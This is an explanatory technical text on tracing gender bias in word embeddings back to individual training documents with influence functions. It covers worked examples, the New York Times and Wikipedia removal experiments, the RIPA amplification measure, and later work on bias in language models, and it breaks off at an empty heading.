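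Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, fitted to 100 measurements by minimising the sum of (θ − x)². The best θ is the average of the measurements, say 50. One measurement is 149, and it contributes 2 × (50 − 149) = −198 to the slope of the loss at 50. The slopes of all 100 measurements add up to zero, so removing this one leaves a slope of 198. Each measurement contributes 2 to the curvature, for a total of 200. The influence function divides the slope by the curvature and estimates that θ falls by 198/200 = 0.99, to 49.01. The true average of the other 99 measurements is 49. The estimate is slightly off because it uses the original curvature of 200, while removing the measurement lowers the curvature to 198.

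With many parameters, the slope is a list of numbers and the curvature is a square table called the Hessian, H, with a row and a column for every parameter. Multiplying by the inverse of the table takes the place of division:

θ̃ ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here n is the number of data points, z is the removed point, ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of that point's loss, and H is the average curvature over all the points. Koh and Liang also derived a version for changing a point's value instead of removing the point. It uses the slope at the new value minus the slope at the old one.

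GloVe needs the second version because the data points in its loss are the rows of the co-occurrence table, one per word, rather than documents. Removing an article lowers some counts in the rows for the words it contains but doesn't delete any rows.

### From 86 million parameters to one word at a time

GloVe's number of parameters is the larger obstacle. The New York Times embedding has a vocabulary of V = 213,687 words and vectors of D = 200 numbers. Each word has one vector as a word and another as a neighbour, plus an offset for each role, so there are 2V(D + 1) parameters, or about 86 million. The Hessian would have 7.4 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang's method avoids writing out the full Hessian, but Brunet and colleagues judged that it would still be too slow.

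They made one simplification instead. When estimating the effect of a removal, they hold the neighbour vectors u and the offsets b and c at their trained values and let only the word vectors w move. Each row's loss then depends on just one moving vector. The loss for the "nurse" row contains the vector for "nurse" and no other word vector, so moving "doctor" has no effect on it. The giant table of curvatures is therefore zero everywhere except in V small blocks along its diagonal, one per word, each 200 by 200. The method can solve for every word separately:

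w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

- gᵢ = Σⱼ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ) uⱼ is the slope of the GloVe loss for word i, at the trained vector and with the original counts.
- g̃ᵢ is the same expression with the counts that remain after the removal.
- Hᵢ = Σⱼ 2 f(Xᵢⱼ) uⱼuⱼᵀ is the curvature block for word i, where uⱼuⱼᵀ is the table of products of every pair of numbers in uⱼ.

Brunet and colleagues write the formula with a factor of 1/V, which cancels a V in their definition of the slope. If training had reached the exact minimum, gᵢ would be zero. In practice training stops a little short of the minimum, so subtracting gᵢ removes the step that more training would have produced anyway.

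The WEAT score depends only on the words in the test, so the method can ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

1. Train GloVe once on the whole corpus and keep all the parameters.
2. For each document, subtract its counts from the table.
3. For each test word that occurs in the document, compute the new vector with the formula above.
4. Compute the WEAT score with the new vectors and subtract it from the original score.

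The science and arts test has 32 words. For all 1.4 million articles, then, a computer has to invert only 32 blocks.

The simplification also brings the problem closer to what the theory requires. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. The full GloVe loss doesn't have that shape because it multiplies unknown word vectors by unknown neighbour vectors. With the neighbour vectors fixed, the loss for each word is a quadratic bowl, as long as the word occurs alongside enough different words to determine all 200 numbers in its vector.

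*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network, though they accurately answer a different question about it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then tested whether influence functions could identify those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

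Because the neighbour vectors are frozen, an article that contains none of the 32 test words gets an estimate of exactly zero, although in a real retraining it could shift the neighbour vectors and, through them, the test words. The table is also symmetric, so an article that lowers the counts in the "nurse" row lowers the same counts in the "nurse" column. A real retraining would therefore move the neighbour vector of "nurse" as well. Only retraining can show how much this matters.

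### A worked removal

Suppose each vector is a single number, and "nurse" has only two neighbours, "she" with u = 1 and "he" with u = −1. A higher w for "nurse" then means a stronger link to "she". The two offsets add up to 3.5 for each pair. In the full corpus, "nurse" occurs 60 times near "she" and 20 times near "he". The document to remove contains 20 of the 60 co-occurrences with "she" and none of those with "he".

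| | "she", before | "he", before | "she", after | "he", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count X | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| log X | 4.094 | 2.996 | 3.689 | 2.996 |
| weight f(X) | 0.682 | 0.299 | 0.503 | 0.299 |
| value of w with no error | 0.594 | 0.504 | 0.189 | 0.504 |

The last row gives the w that would fit each count perfectly. For "she" before the removal, w + 3.5 has to equal 4.094, so w is 0.594. No single number fits both counts, and the loss is smallest at the weighted average:

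w = (0.682 × 0.594 + 0.299 × 0.504) / (0.682 + 0.299) = 0.567

To estimate the new vector, take the slope at 0.567 with the new counts:

g̃ = 2 × 0.503 × (0.567 − 0.189) + 2 × 0.299 × (0.567 − 0.504) = 0.418

The slope with the old counts is zero, and the old curvature is 2 × (0.682 + 0.299) = 1.962. The estimate is therefore 0.567 − 0.418/1.962 = 0.354.

An exact refit, with the neighbour vectors and offsets still fixed, is the weighted average of the new values:

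w̃ = (0.503 × 0.189 + 0.299 × 0.504) / (0.503 + 0.299) = 0.306

The estimate has the right direction but covers only 82% of the change. As with the 100 measurements, it falls short because it uses the curvature from before the removal. Removing the document lowered the weight for "she", which reduced the curvature from 1.962 to 1.604, and dividing the slope by 1.604 would have given 0.306. The gap is large because the document held a third of the pair's 60 counts. If it had held only one, the estimate would have covered 99% of the change.

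*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the two calculations. The one with the updated curvature is a single step of Newton's method. It matches the refit here because a Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss. It takes more computation than an influence function because it needs a new inverse for each removal, while an influence function reuses the same one.

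This shortfall also appears in other settings. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from logistic regression models on five datasets. The influence function estimates of each group's effect were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues also showed that neither pattern has to hold in general. Still, it seems sensible to trust an influence function more for finding the documents that matter most than for measuring the exact size of their effect.

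### The bias gradient

The same approximation can also estimate how fast the bias score would rise if the count in a single cell of the table, which records one pair of words, went up slightly. Brunet and colleagues call the full set of these rates the bias gradient. Each rate is the product of how fast the score changes as a word's vector moves and how fast the vector moves as the count changes.

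In the example, one more "she" near "nurse" raises w by about 0.012, and one more "he" lowers it by about 0.016. The rarer pair, "he" and "nurse", has the larger effect despite its lower weight, because adding one co-occurrence to 20 changes the logarithm more than adding one to 60.

For the New York Times corpus, the gradient has about 46 billion cells, but after the simplification only the rows for the 32 test words contain nonzero values. Multiplying each cell by a document's count for that word pair and adding up the results gives a second, cruder estimate of the document's differential bias. The gradient can also show which word pairs contribute most to a stereotype, regardless of which documents they come from.

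The bias gradient fails for pairs of words that never co-occur. The weight f(X) = (X/100)^(3/4) gets steeper as the count X approaches zero. Its slope is ten times as large at a count of 0.0001 as at 1, and infinite at zero, so no finite rate describes the first appearance of a new pair. This is a problem only when adding documents, since a count that is already zero can't fall. Most cells in the table are empty, and a new article will often put a test word near a word it has never appeared near before. The gradient can predict the effect of adding more of the existing combinations, but not the effect of adding, for example, the first article to mention "hers" near "telescope". The update formula has less trouble here because it compares two counts instead of taking the slope at one of them.

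Word2vec never builds a table of counts, so it needs a different version of the estimate. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2020) derived one for skip-gram in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*. Their method uses the inverse Hessian to combine the gradient of the WEAT score with the gradient of the skip-gram loss on one stretch of training text. The result estimates how that text affects the bias score, even though skip-gram's training doesn't use WEAT.

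### What "contribution" means

Brunet and colleagues describe differential bias as a document's incremental contribution to the total bias. These contributions need not add up to the total, although they write that differential bias "decomposes the total bias". Suppose the document in the "nurse" example is split into two, each with 10 of the co-occurrences with "she". Removing either half alone moves the refitted vector by 0.12, but removing both moves it by 0.26. Because of the logarithm and the weight, each lost co-occurrence has a larger effect as the total shrinks, and WEAT's division by the standard deviation makes the relationship even less linear. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate for a set of documents isn't exactly the sum of the separate estimates, though they found it close in practice. They therefore calculate it afresh for each set. In principle, a thousand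 articles that all repeat one association could each have a tiny differential bias and together account for most of the score.

A document's contribution in this sense is the answer to a "what if" question. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question is complete only when it specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the data and how the model responds to that change. For differential bias, the behaviour is a score such as the WEAT effect size, the change is the removal of a document, and the response is a GloVe embedding retrained with the same settings. In an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects exactly, Li and colleagues found that ranking training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight.

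*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) uses differential bias, which describes the effect of removing a document, to set document weights. The method lowers the counts from documents that raise the bias and increases the counts from documents that reduce it. On Simple English Wikipedia, the science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461, averaged over ten trials. The starting score is odd, because Brunet and colleagues had measured 0.957 on a corpus with the same number of articles and words, using nearly identical settings. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference in averages, and McGovern doesn't discuss the gap.

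Differential bias uses the same algorithm with and without the document, which limits what it can show about where bias comes from. If a version of GloVe doubled every number in the "nurse" example, removing the document would lower the value for "nurse" from 1.13 to 0.61, and the document's contribution would be 0.52 instead of 0.26. Half of that 0.52 would come from the algorithm, but the calculation would attribute all of it to the document.

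## Removing the documents from the New York Times and Wikipedia

Brunet and colleagues tested their predictions by removing articles from both of their corpora, retraining GloVe on the rest, and comparing the new bias scores with the predicted ones.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words of text | 17 million | 976 million |
| Different words in the vocabulary | 44,806 | 213,687 |
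| Numbers per vector | 75 | 200 |
| Analogy questions answered correctly | 35% | 54% |
| Science and arts score | 0.957 (± 0.150) | 1.14 (± 0.124) |
| Instruments and weapons score | 0.108 (± 0.213) | 1.32 (± 0.056) |

The New York Times articles run from January 1987 to June 2007. The Wikipedia embedding is small and rather crude, while the New York Times embedding is closer to what a company or research group would use. Each score is the average from ten trainings on the same text, followed by the standard deviation across those trainings.

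The science and arts score comes from the same gender WEAT as before. The other WEAT compares 25 musical instruments with 25 weapons on their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words. Brunet and colleagues included it as a harmless association, such as "harp" lying closer to "rainbow" than "grenade" does. On Wikipedia this association was too weak to distinguish from zero. They kept the test because a method that predicts changes in a score should work whatever the starting score.

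### Why they removed articles in groups

The estimated effect of a single article is too small to check by removing the article, retraining and comparing the results. Even the most influential article in the Times has an estimated effect of only 0.52% of the science and arts score, or about 0.006, and the standard deviation between identical training runs is 20 times as large. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, would remove this variation only if the whole training ran on a single processor thread, which was too slow.

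Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, had already measured how much embeddings vary. They used four algorithms and six fairly small corpora, including sports articles from the Times, posts from a science forum on Reddit and the opinions of two American appeals courts. For each combination they trained 50 embeddings on identical text, 50 on the same documents in shuffled order, and 50 on resampled documents. Each resampled corpus had as many documents as the original, drawn from it at random with repeats, so it lacked about 37% of the original documents.

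Shuffling made almost no difference. Resampling made the cosines vary more under all four algorithms, although the increase was smaller for the one based on PPMI. Antoniak and Mimno list the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in seven embeddings, all trained on resampled opinions of the same court. No word is on all seven lists. One list has "viability" and "abortion" near the top, and another has "incarceration" and "visit". Two legal scholars, each with only one of these embeddings, could give convincing but different accounts of how judges think of pregnancy. Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging over resampled corpora, and in their talk on the paper they say about 20 are needed.

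Their result is independent evidence that the presence of particular documents matters. It also means that the ± 0.124 for the Times is too small for anyone who treats the newspaper as a sample of, say, American journalism. That figure covers only the randomness of training, and a different selection of articles would add more variation.

Brunet and colleagues removed articles in groups so that the effects would be large enough to measure. They ranked all the articles by estimated differential bias and took groups from both ends. The groups from each end contained 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 articles for Wikipedia, and 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 for the Times. Two corpora and two tests gave 40 targeted groups in total. They also drew 36 groups at random, 30 from Wikipedia and six 10,000-article groups from the Times. For every group, they trained five new embeddings on the remaining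 articles and averaged the scores.

### What happened to the scores

Removing a targeted group of documents changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases. The two exceptions were both groups of ten Wikipedia articles. Removing a random group changed the score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, both from Wikipedia and both on the instruments test alone. Chance would produce about that many, because a 5% threshold gives a false positive about once in 20 comparisons. Removing 10,000 random articles from the Times had no detectable effect.

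Removing 10,000 selected ones had a very large effect. These are the science and arts scores for the Times, which Brunet and colleagues gave in their conference talk:

| | Without the 10,000 articles that raise the score most | All articles | Without the 10,000 articles that lower it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −1.27 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| word2vec | 0.11 | 1.35 | 1.6 |

Ten thousand articles are 0.7% of the corpus. Removing 1,000 (0.07%) was enough to push the GloVe score below zero, making science words the more female set. On Wikipedia, removing 100 articles (0.34%) was enough. Accuracy on analogy questions didn't noticeably change, so the removals hadn't simply damaged the embeddings.

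The word2vec row is a useful check because the estimates came from GloVe. Brunet and colleagues used the CBOW form of word2vec, with the same vocabulary, vector length and window. The score responded less than GloVe's did but still fell almost to zero, so the articles' influence isn't due only to GloVe's loss function. The removals also had the expected effect on a different measure, the position of the science and arts words along a gender direction.

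The predictions were close to the results. Across the targeted groups, r² (the share of the variation in the results that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for) was 0.986 and 0.993 for the two tests on Wikipedia, and 0.995 and 0.997 on the Times.

These figures are a little less impressive than they look. Each one rests on ten groups, and the groups are nested, so the 1,000 most influential articles include the 300 most influential. If the articles push the score in the predicted direction at all, larger groups will move it further, and ten points spread between −1.27 and 1.7 will lie fairly close to a line even if the ranking within each group is poor. The r² can also be high when the predicted changes are the wrong size. When a removal reversed the sign of the score, the estimates were too small, as they were in the "nurse" example. The experiment is good evidence that the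 method finds groups of articles that affect the score, but it doesn't test the estimate for any single article.

### Choosing articles by counting

A simpler method would calculate WEAT directly from the corpus, using the rows of the PPMI table as vectors. Subtracting an article's counts and recalculating the score would require no training.

The co-occurrence counts contain gender stereotypes. In the Times, according to Brunet and colleagues, "engineer" occurs near "he" 6.25 times as often as near "she", while for "nurse" the ratio is 0.55. The ratio for all words together is 3.53, so "pretty" leans slightly towards "she" even though its ratio is 3.07. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for the overall ratio automatically.

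Brunet and colleagues used both methods to pick Wikipedia articles, removed them, and retrained GloVe ten times for each group. The science and arts score changed as follows:

| Aim | Articles removed | Picked by PPMI | Picked by influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the score | 10 | −4% | −40% |
| | 30 | −23% | −57% |
| | 100 | −50% | −147% |
| | 300 | −67% | −187% |
| Raise the score | 10 | −0.5% | +32% |
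| | 30 | +20% | +53% |
| | 100 | +15% | +79% |
| | 300 | +47% | +84% |

The influence function did better every time, by a factor of ten for the smallest group. One likely reason is that PMI can be very high for a pair of words that occurs only once or twice, while GloVe gives such pairs almost no weight. An article full of such pairs can therefore change the PPMI score a lot but barely change the GloVe score. The comparison favours the influence function, because Brunet and colleagues derived it from GloVe's loss and then tested it on GloVe, but it is still the right comparison for finding out which articles shape a GloVe embedding.

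They also checked how well the counts predict GloVe's scores in general. They made 2,000 sets of random words, calculated the WEAT effect size for each set from the PPMI table and from GloVe, and found an r² of 0.725 between the two. Most of these sets have nothing to do with stereotypes, so the result doesn't show that 72.5% of the bias comes from the text and the rest from the algorithm. The unexplained 27.5% may include chance variation between training runs and the difference between first-order and second-order association, as well as anything that GloVe adds. Scores from GloVe and word2vec embeddings of the same text agreed only slightly better, with an r² of 0.803.

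Nor does the 72.5% rule out amplification, since doubling every association leaves the effect size unchanged.

### What the articles were about

Brunet and colleagues list the 25 Times articles that most lower the science and arts score and the 25 that most raise it. Most of them make sense. Among those that lower the score, the second most influential is "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, and many others include interviews with female doctors or scientists. Those that raise it are mainly about male scientists and engineers. The most influential is an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand, and another reports the election of 60 new members, nearly all men, to the Academy of Sciences.

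An article can raise the bias score without being prejudiced. A fair obituary of a male astronomer strengthens the link between men and astronomy because "he" and "his" occur throughout. The second most influential article in this direction is about the gunman who attacked the University of Iowa's physics and astronomy department in 1991, and its author expressed no opinion about women in science. These articles reflect a pattern in who appears in the news, which depends on both who held scientific jobs and whom editors chose to cover.

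A few articles affect the bias score in the opposite direction from what their content suggests. "The Guide", a list of events on Long Island, raises the score even though it mentions an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group. Brunet and colleagues found only two or three articles that seemed entirely unrelated to the theme.

Some of the 50 contain none of the science or arts words in the test, but do contain some of the gender words and synonyms of the science or arts words. GloVe's loss explains how this can happen. Suppose an article has "hers" near "telescope", which isn't a test word. Training then pulls the vector for "hers" towards the neighbour vector of "telescope". The vector for "astronomy" already points towards that neighbour vector, because "astronomy" also occurs near "telescope" throughout the corpus. "Hers" therefore ends up closer to "astronomy", although the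 two words never occurred together. A search for articles in which test words occur together would miss these articles.

### A few rare words

Some form of "astronomy" or "astronomer" is in 13 of the 50 titles in the list. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the articles either dealt with astronomy or contained "hers", and that "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their respective sets. They found that the removals moved rare test words the most, with an r² of 0.828 between how far each word moved relative to the others and the logarithm of its frequency.

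This is unsurprising, because GloVe fits logarithms of counts, so the same change in a count has a larger effect for a rare word pair, as in the "nurse" example. The WEAT score gives "hers" and "she" equal weight, although "she" is far more common. Anyone who wants to change the score, honestly or dishonestly, can therefore concentrate on the few articles that contain the rarest test words.

Rare test words can also appear in the text with a meaning the test didn't intend. Four of the 25 articles that lower the score most are about hormone treatment for women. Brunet and colleagues don't explain why, but an acronym may be responsible. A large trial of the period, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, was known as HERS. The test words are all in lower case, and if the articles are converted to lower case too, the trial's name becomes identical to the pronoun. Reports on the trial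 would then put "hers" among scientific words and make science look more female. The same list includes an article about the sale of Neiman Marcus, a department store famous for the "his and hers" gifts in its Christmas catalogue.

Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the score. The evidence on rare words mostly suggests that the test is fragile, but the reversal could also mean that a small part of the newspaper contained most of the stereotype.

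Another reason to doubt that the stereotype was confined to those 1,000 articles is that the score is a balance between articles that raise it and articles that lower it. Suppose that 60 articles each raise a score by one point and 40 each lower it by one point, for a total of 20. Removing 25 of the 60 brings the score to −5, even though 35 articles that raise it remain. The score in the Times reversed because the thousand articles removed had all raised it. The estimates for the 25 Times articles that raise the score most add up to less than 6% of it, so no handful of articles accounts for the association.

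Fragility may not fully explain the drop, though. If the removals had disturbed only "hers" and "astronomy", the word2vec score probably wouldn't have fallen as far as 0.11, unless those two words are just as unstable in word2vec. Brunet and colleagues used the same 32 words to pick the articles and to measure the effect in GloVe, in word2vec and along the gender direction. A better test would measure the effect with a different list of words for the same stereotype, such as "biology", "sculpture" and "mother". In their talk, the researchers named as future work measures that depend on more words, and tests of whether the removals change how software that uses the embeddings behaves.

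### Race and amplification

Neither of the two tests concerns race, so the experiment provides no evidence about where the link between Black names and unpleasant words comes from. Race would also have been harder to study this way, because the racial tests use first names, many of which are rare in newspapers, and a few articles can shift the vectors of the rarest words most.

Silva and colleagues applied their version of the method to a racial test. They trained skip-gram on 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each pairing a slanted sentence with an editor's neutral revision, and looked for the text that contributed most to four WEAT scores, one of which measured the association between race and pleasantness. On a much simpler problem that involved no words, grouping artificial data into three clusters, they compared their estimates with the actual effect of removing single data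 points. The correlation between estimated and actual influence was above 0.8 for every point in one cluster, but for only 52% and 44% of the points in the other two. This is weaker support than Brunet and colleagues got by retraining embeddings.

Removing documents also can't show whether the algorithm amplifies bias, because the algorithm stays the same throughout. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in the text with those in SGNS vectors and found that SGNS strengthens them for stereotyped words, but not for most words.

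In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the training text of the language model OLMo 7B with its output. They counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned each of 220 occupations, using up to 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, the model's public training corpus. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words. They then had the model write over three million short texts about the same occupations. On average, the male or female share was 25 percentage points from an even split in the corpus and 35 points from it in the base model's texts. In texts from two versions further trained on instructions, the distances were 21 and 25 points.

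Part of the rise from 25 to 35 may come from how the texts were counted rather than from amplification. Thaler and colleagues discarded every generated text that contained both male and female words. Suppose each text has two gendered words, each with an independent 70% chance of being male. Both are male in 49% of texts and both are female in 9%, so 84% of the remaining texts are male, compared with 70% of the words. The distortion is smaller in real texts, which are usually about one person, but it goes in the same direction as the reported effect.

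### Reducing an article's weight instead of deleting it

McGovern's source-criticism method uses the estimates to give less weight to articles that raise a bias score. If removing an article would lower the score by 0.02, the method subtracts only 2% of that article's counts. The instruments and weapons score fell from 1.04 to 0.964, a smaller drop than for science and arts.

These results are weaker evidence than the removals because McGovern didn't retrain GloVe on the adjusted counts. The method calculates new vectors for the test words with the influence formula and leaves all the other vectors unchanged, so the lower scores are estimates. Accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35%, which is unsurprising since nearly all of the 44,806 vectors were the same as before. The starting score of 1.04 is again puzzling, because Brunet and colleagues measured 0.108 for instruments and weapons on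 what appears to be the same corpus.

McGovern points out that the calculation has to be redone for every test. This is a serious limit if rare words drive the scores. Adjusting the articles that contain "hers" may improve the score on one test and leave the rest of the stereotype in place.

### Tracing bias in language models

Researchers have since studied the same question in language models, where retraining takes far more computation and there is no table of counts from which to subtract an article. One way around this is to plant biased examples in the training data, so that researchers know in advance which ones a method should find. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a 2025 paper on finding harmful training examples, describes a test with 150 gender-biased biographies among 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers ranked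 all the biographies by estimated influence on biased answers, removed the top 100 and retrained the model. *f-INE* (2025) addresses the problem that forced Brunet and colleagues to work with groups of documents. It tests statistically whether an example's influence can be distinguished from the variation between training runs. In one experiment, the researchers planted 50 instructions with answers slanted against a public figure such as Joe Biden.

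Planted examples are probably easier to find than Times articles such as an astronomer's obituary, because someone wrote or chose the planted ones to produce the bias. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of removing a single example may be the wrong thing to estimate for language models, since it changes so much from one training run to the next and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

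Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared models whose training data lacked a whole source. They used two collections of sentence pairs, each pair with one stereotyped sentence and one not, and counted how often a model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both collections, while the race scores rose on one and fell on the other. Whether Reddit makes a model more racially biased therefore depends on the test, much as the results for the Times depended on a few rare words.

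Chance can still affect the scores at this scale. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in random seed. The overall scores varied little, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points, but on one collection the score for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44 points between the highest and lowest seeds. In the experiment with missing sources, that score rose whichever source was missing. Those comparisons all use the same model trained on the full data, so an unusually low score for that model could produce the whole pattern.

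## Comparing each word's gender association in the text and in the vectors

Measuring amplification requires a score with the same units in the text and in the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived one for SGNS in 2019. They trained SGNS on Wikipedia, used the co-occurrence counts to calculate how strongly each word should be associated with men or women, and compared this with the association in the word's trained vector.

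### A gender score for both

They call the score the relational inner product association, or RIPA. With m for the vector of "man" and f for the vector of "woman", the score of a word w is

RIPA(w) = w · (m − f) / |m − f|

A positive score indicates a male association and a negative score a female one. RIPA resembles the cosine with the gender direction. The main difference, as *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) notes, is that RIPA divides by the length of the pair's difference vector but not by the length of w.

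This matters because SGNS fits dot products, not cosines, to the counts. With no reconstruction error, the dot product of w with u(man), the neighbour vector of "man", is PMI(w, man) − log k. Subtracting the same expression for "woman" removes both log k and the overall frequency of w:

w · (u(man) − u(woman)) = PMI(w, man) − PMI(w, woman) = log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]

Here p(w | man) is the share of all the neighbours of "man" that are w. Anyone with the corpus can count it.

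RIPA uses the word vectors of "man" and "woman", though, not their neighbour vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore assume that every neighbour vector is the same multiple, λ, of the corresponding word vector, so that w · (m − f) is 1/λ times the log ratio. The length |m − f| comes from earlier work. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, showed that under the same assumption

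λ |m − f|² = α − csPMI(man, woman)

where csPMI(x, y) is PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and α is a constant that depends on how often words occur near themselves. Together these give the score that a word would have if the vectors reproduced the counts exactly:

expected RIPA(w) = log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)] / √(λ × (α − csPMI(man, woman)))

The denominator is the same for every word, so the expected score is a fixed multiple of the log ratio.

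Suppose "man" has 1,000,000 neighbours in a corpus and "woman" has 500,000, and "nurse" accounts for 200 of the neighbours of "man" and 300 of those of "woman". The shares are 0.0002 and 0.0006, and the logarithm of their ratio is −1.10. Ethayarajh and colleagues used λ = 1 and α = −1, and their average csPMI on Wikipedia was −11.16 for the "family" pairs, such as "king" and "queen", in a standard set of analogy questions. With these values, the denominator is √10.16, or 3.19, and the expected score is −1.10/3.19, or −0.34. SGNS has amplified the association if the trained vector for "nurse" scores −0.60, and weakened it if the vector scores −0.10.

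### The results on Wikipedia

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared stereotyped words ("nurse"), gender-specific words ("queen") and neutral words. They took the first two groups from the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published, and randomly sampled the neutral group from other words that occur at least 10,000 times. For each word, they averaged the score over the same ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, then took the absolute value.

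| Group | Words | Average in the text | Average in the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Gender-specific | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The increases for stereotyped and gender-specific words are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the small decrease for neutral words isn't (p = 0.84). Since most of the vocabulary resembles the neutral group, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that SGNS doesn't make most words more gendered than they are in the text, but does so for stereotyped and gender-specific words.

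Single words vary a lot around these averages:

| Word | Group | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | stereotyped | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | stereotyped | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | stereotyped | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | stereotyped | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | gender-specific | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | gender-specific | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| hormonal | neutral | −0.326 | −0.551 |
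| ballpark | neutral | 0.254 | 0.050 |

"Nurse" is far more strongly female in the vectors than in the text. With the denominator from the example, its text score of −0.190 means that it is about 1.8 times as likely to occur near a female word as near the male counterpart. Getting its vector score of −1.047 from counts alone would take a factor of about 28. "Doctor" is less gendered in the vectors than in the text. "Architect" went from slightly female in the text to male in the vectors. Because the averages ignore signs, this counts as an increase of 0.099, although the score moved by 0.225.

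"Neutral" is a loose label here. In the text, "hormonal" is more gendered than the average stereotyped word.

### Distortion or a fuller reading

Ethayarajh and colleagues weren't surprised by the amplification, which they attribute to second-order association. The vector for "nurse" can move towards the vector for "woman" because the two appear near the same words in the text. Vectors with few dimensions preserve such shared patterns better than the details of individual pairs, so the dot product of two word vectors can be higher than the pair's PMI.

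A simulation in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling* (2019) supports part of this explanation. It used an artificial corpus in which some words shared neighbours directly and others only indirectly. SGNS captured the indirect overlap, much as singular value decomposition does, while a plain PMI table did not. But the experiment didn't involve gender, and it doesn't show that this mechanism accounts for the whole rise from 0.253 to 0.450.

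Whether the rise is a distortion depends on what counts as a gender association in the text. The expected score is based only on how often a word occurs near the twenty words in the gendered pairs. If Wikipedia often mentions nurses near "pregnant", "convent" or "sister", that also associates nurses with women, but the expected score doesn't include it.

The results for "doctor" and "housekeeper" suggest that this baseline misses a lot. Their scores in the text are almost the same, −0.135 and −0.132, so by direct counts Wikipedia links doctors with women about as strongly as it does housekeepers. This may be because writers mention a doctor's sex more often when she is a woman, as they do with male nurses. In the vectors, the scores are far apart, −0.059 for "doctor" and −0.927 for "housekeeper", which is closer to how people understand the words. So SGNS amplifies gender relative to direct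 co-occurrence, but it may not exaggerate what the text as a whole conveys.

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue, by contrast, that second-order association brings in neighbours that have little to do with gender. In their Wikipedia embedding, the neighbours that contributed most to the female association of "nurse" included "midwife", "matron" and "nursing", and those that contributed to the male association of "CEO" included "billionaire" and "banker". A medical word may therefore count as female only because it resembles "midwife".

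They tested this by comparing gender scores with women's share of US occupations. For each method, they calculated one score from cosines and one from the direct association between an occupation and the gendered words. For GloVe and skip-gram, they reconstructed the direct association from the trained word vectors and neighbour vectors. These are the rank correlations:

| Method and score | 40 occupations (Department of Labor) | 96 occupations (census) |
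|---|---|---|
| PPMI table, cosine | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| PPMI table, direct | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GloVe, cosine | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GloVe, direct | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Skip-gram, cosine | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Skip-gram, direct | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Direct association did better in five of the six comparisons, which supports Rekabsaz and colleagues' criticism of cosines. They write that it did better consistently, but GloVe on the first list is an exception. The best direct scores came from the skip-gram vectors rather than the PPMI table, so compression apparently improved the direct associations, perhaps by smoothing out chance variation in the counts. The lists have only 40 and 96 occupations, so differences of this size could be partly luck. The job market is also an imperfect standard for what a text contains.

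Neither study shows how much of the extra 0.2 for stereotyped words comes from real information in the rest of the text and how much comes from the associations of words that are merely similar.

### How much depends on the assumptions

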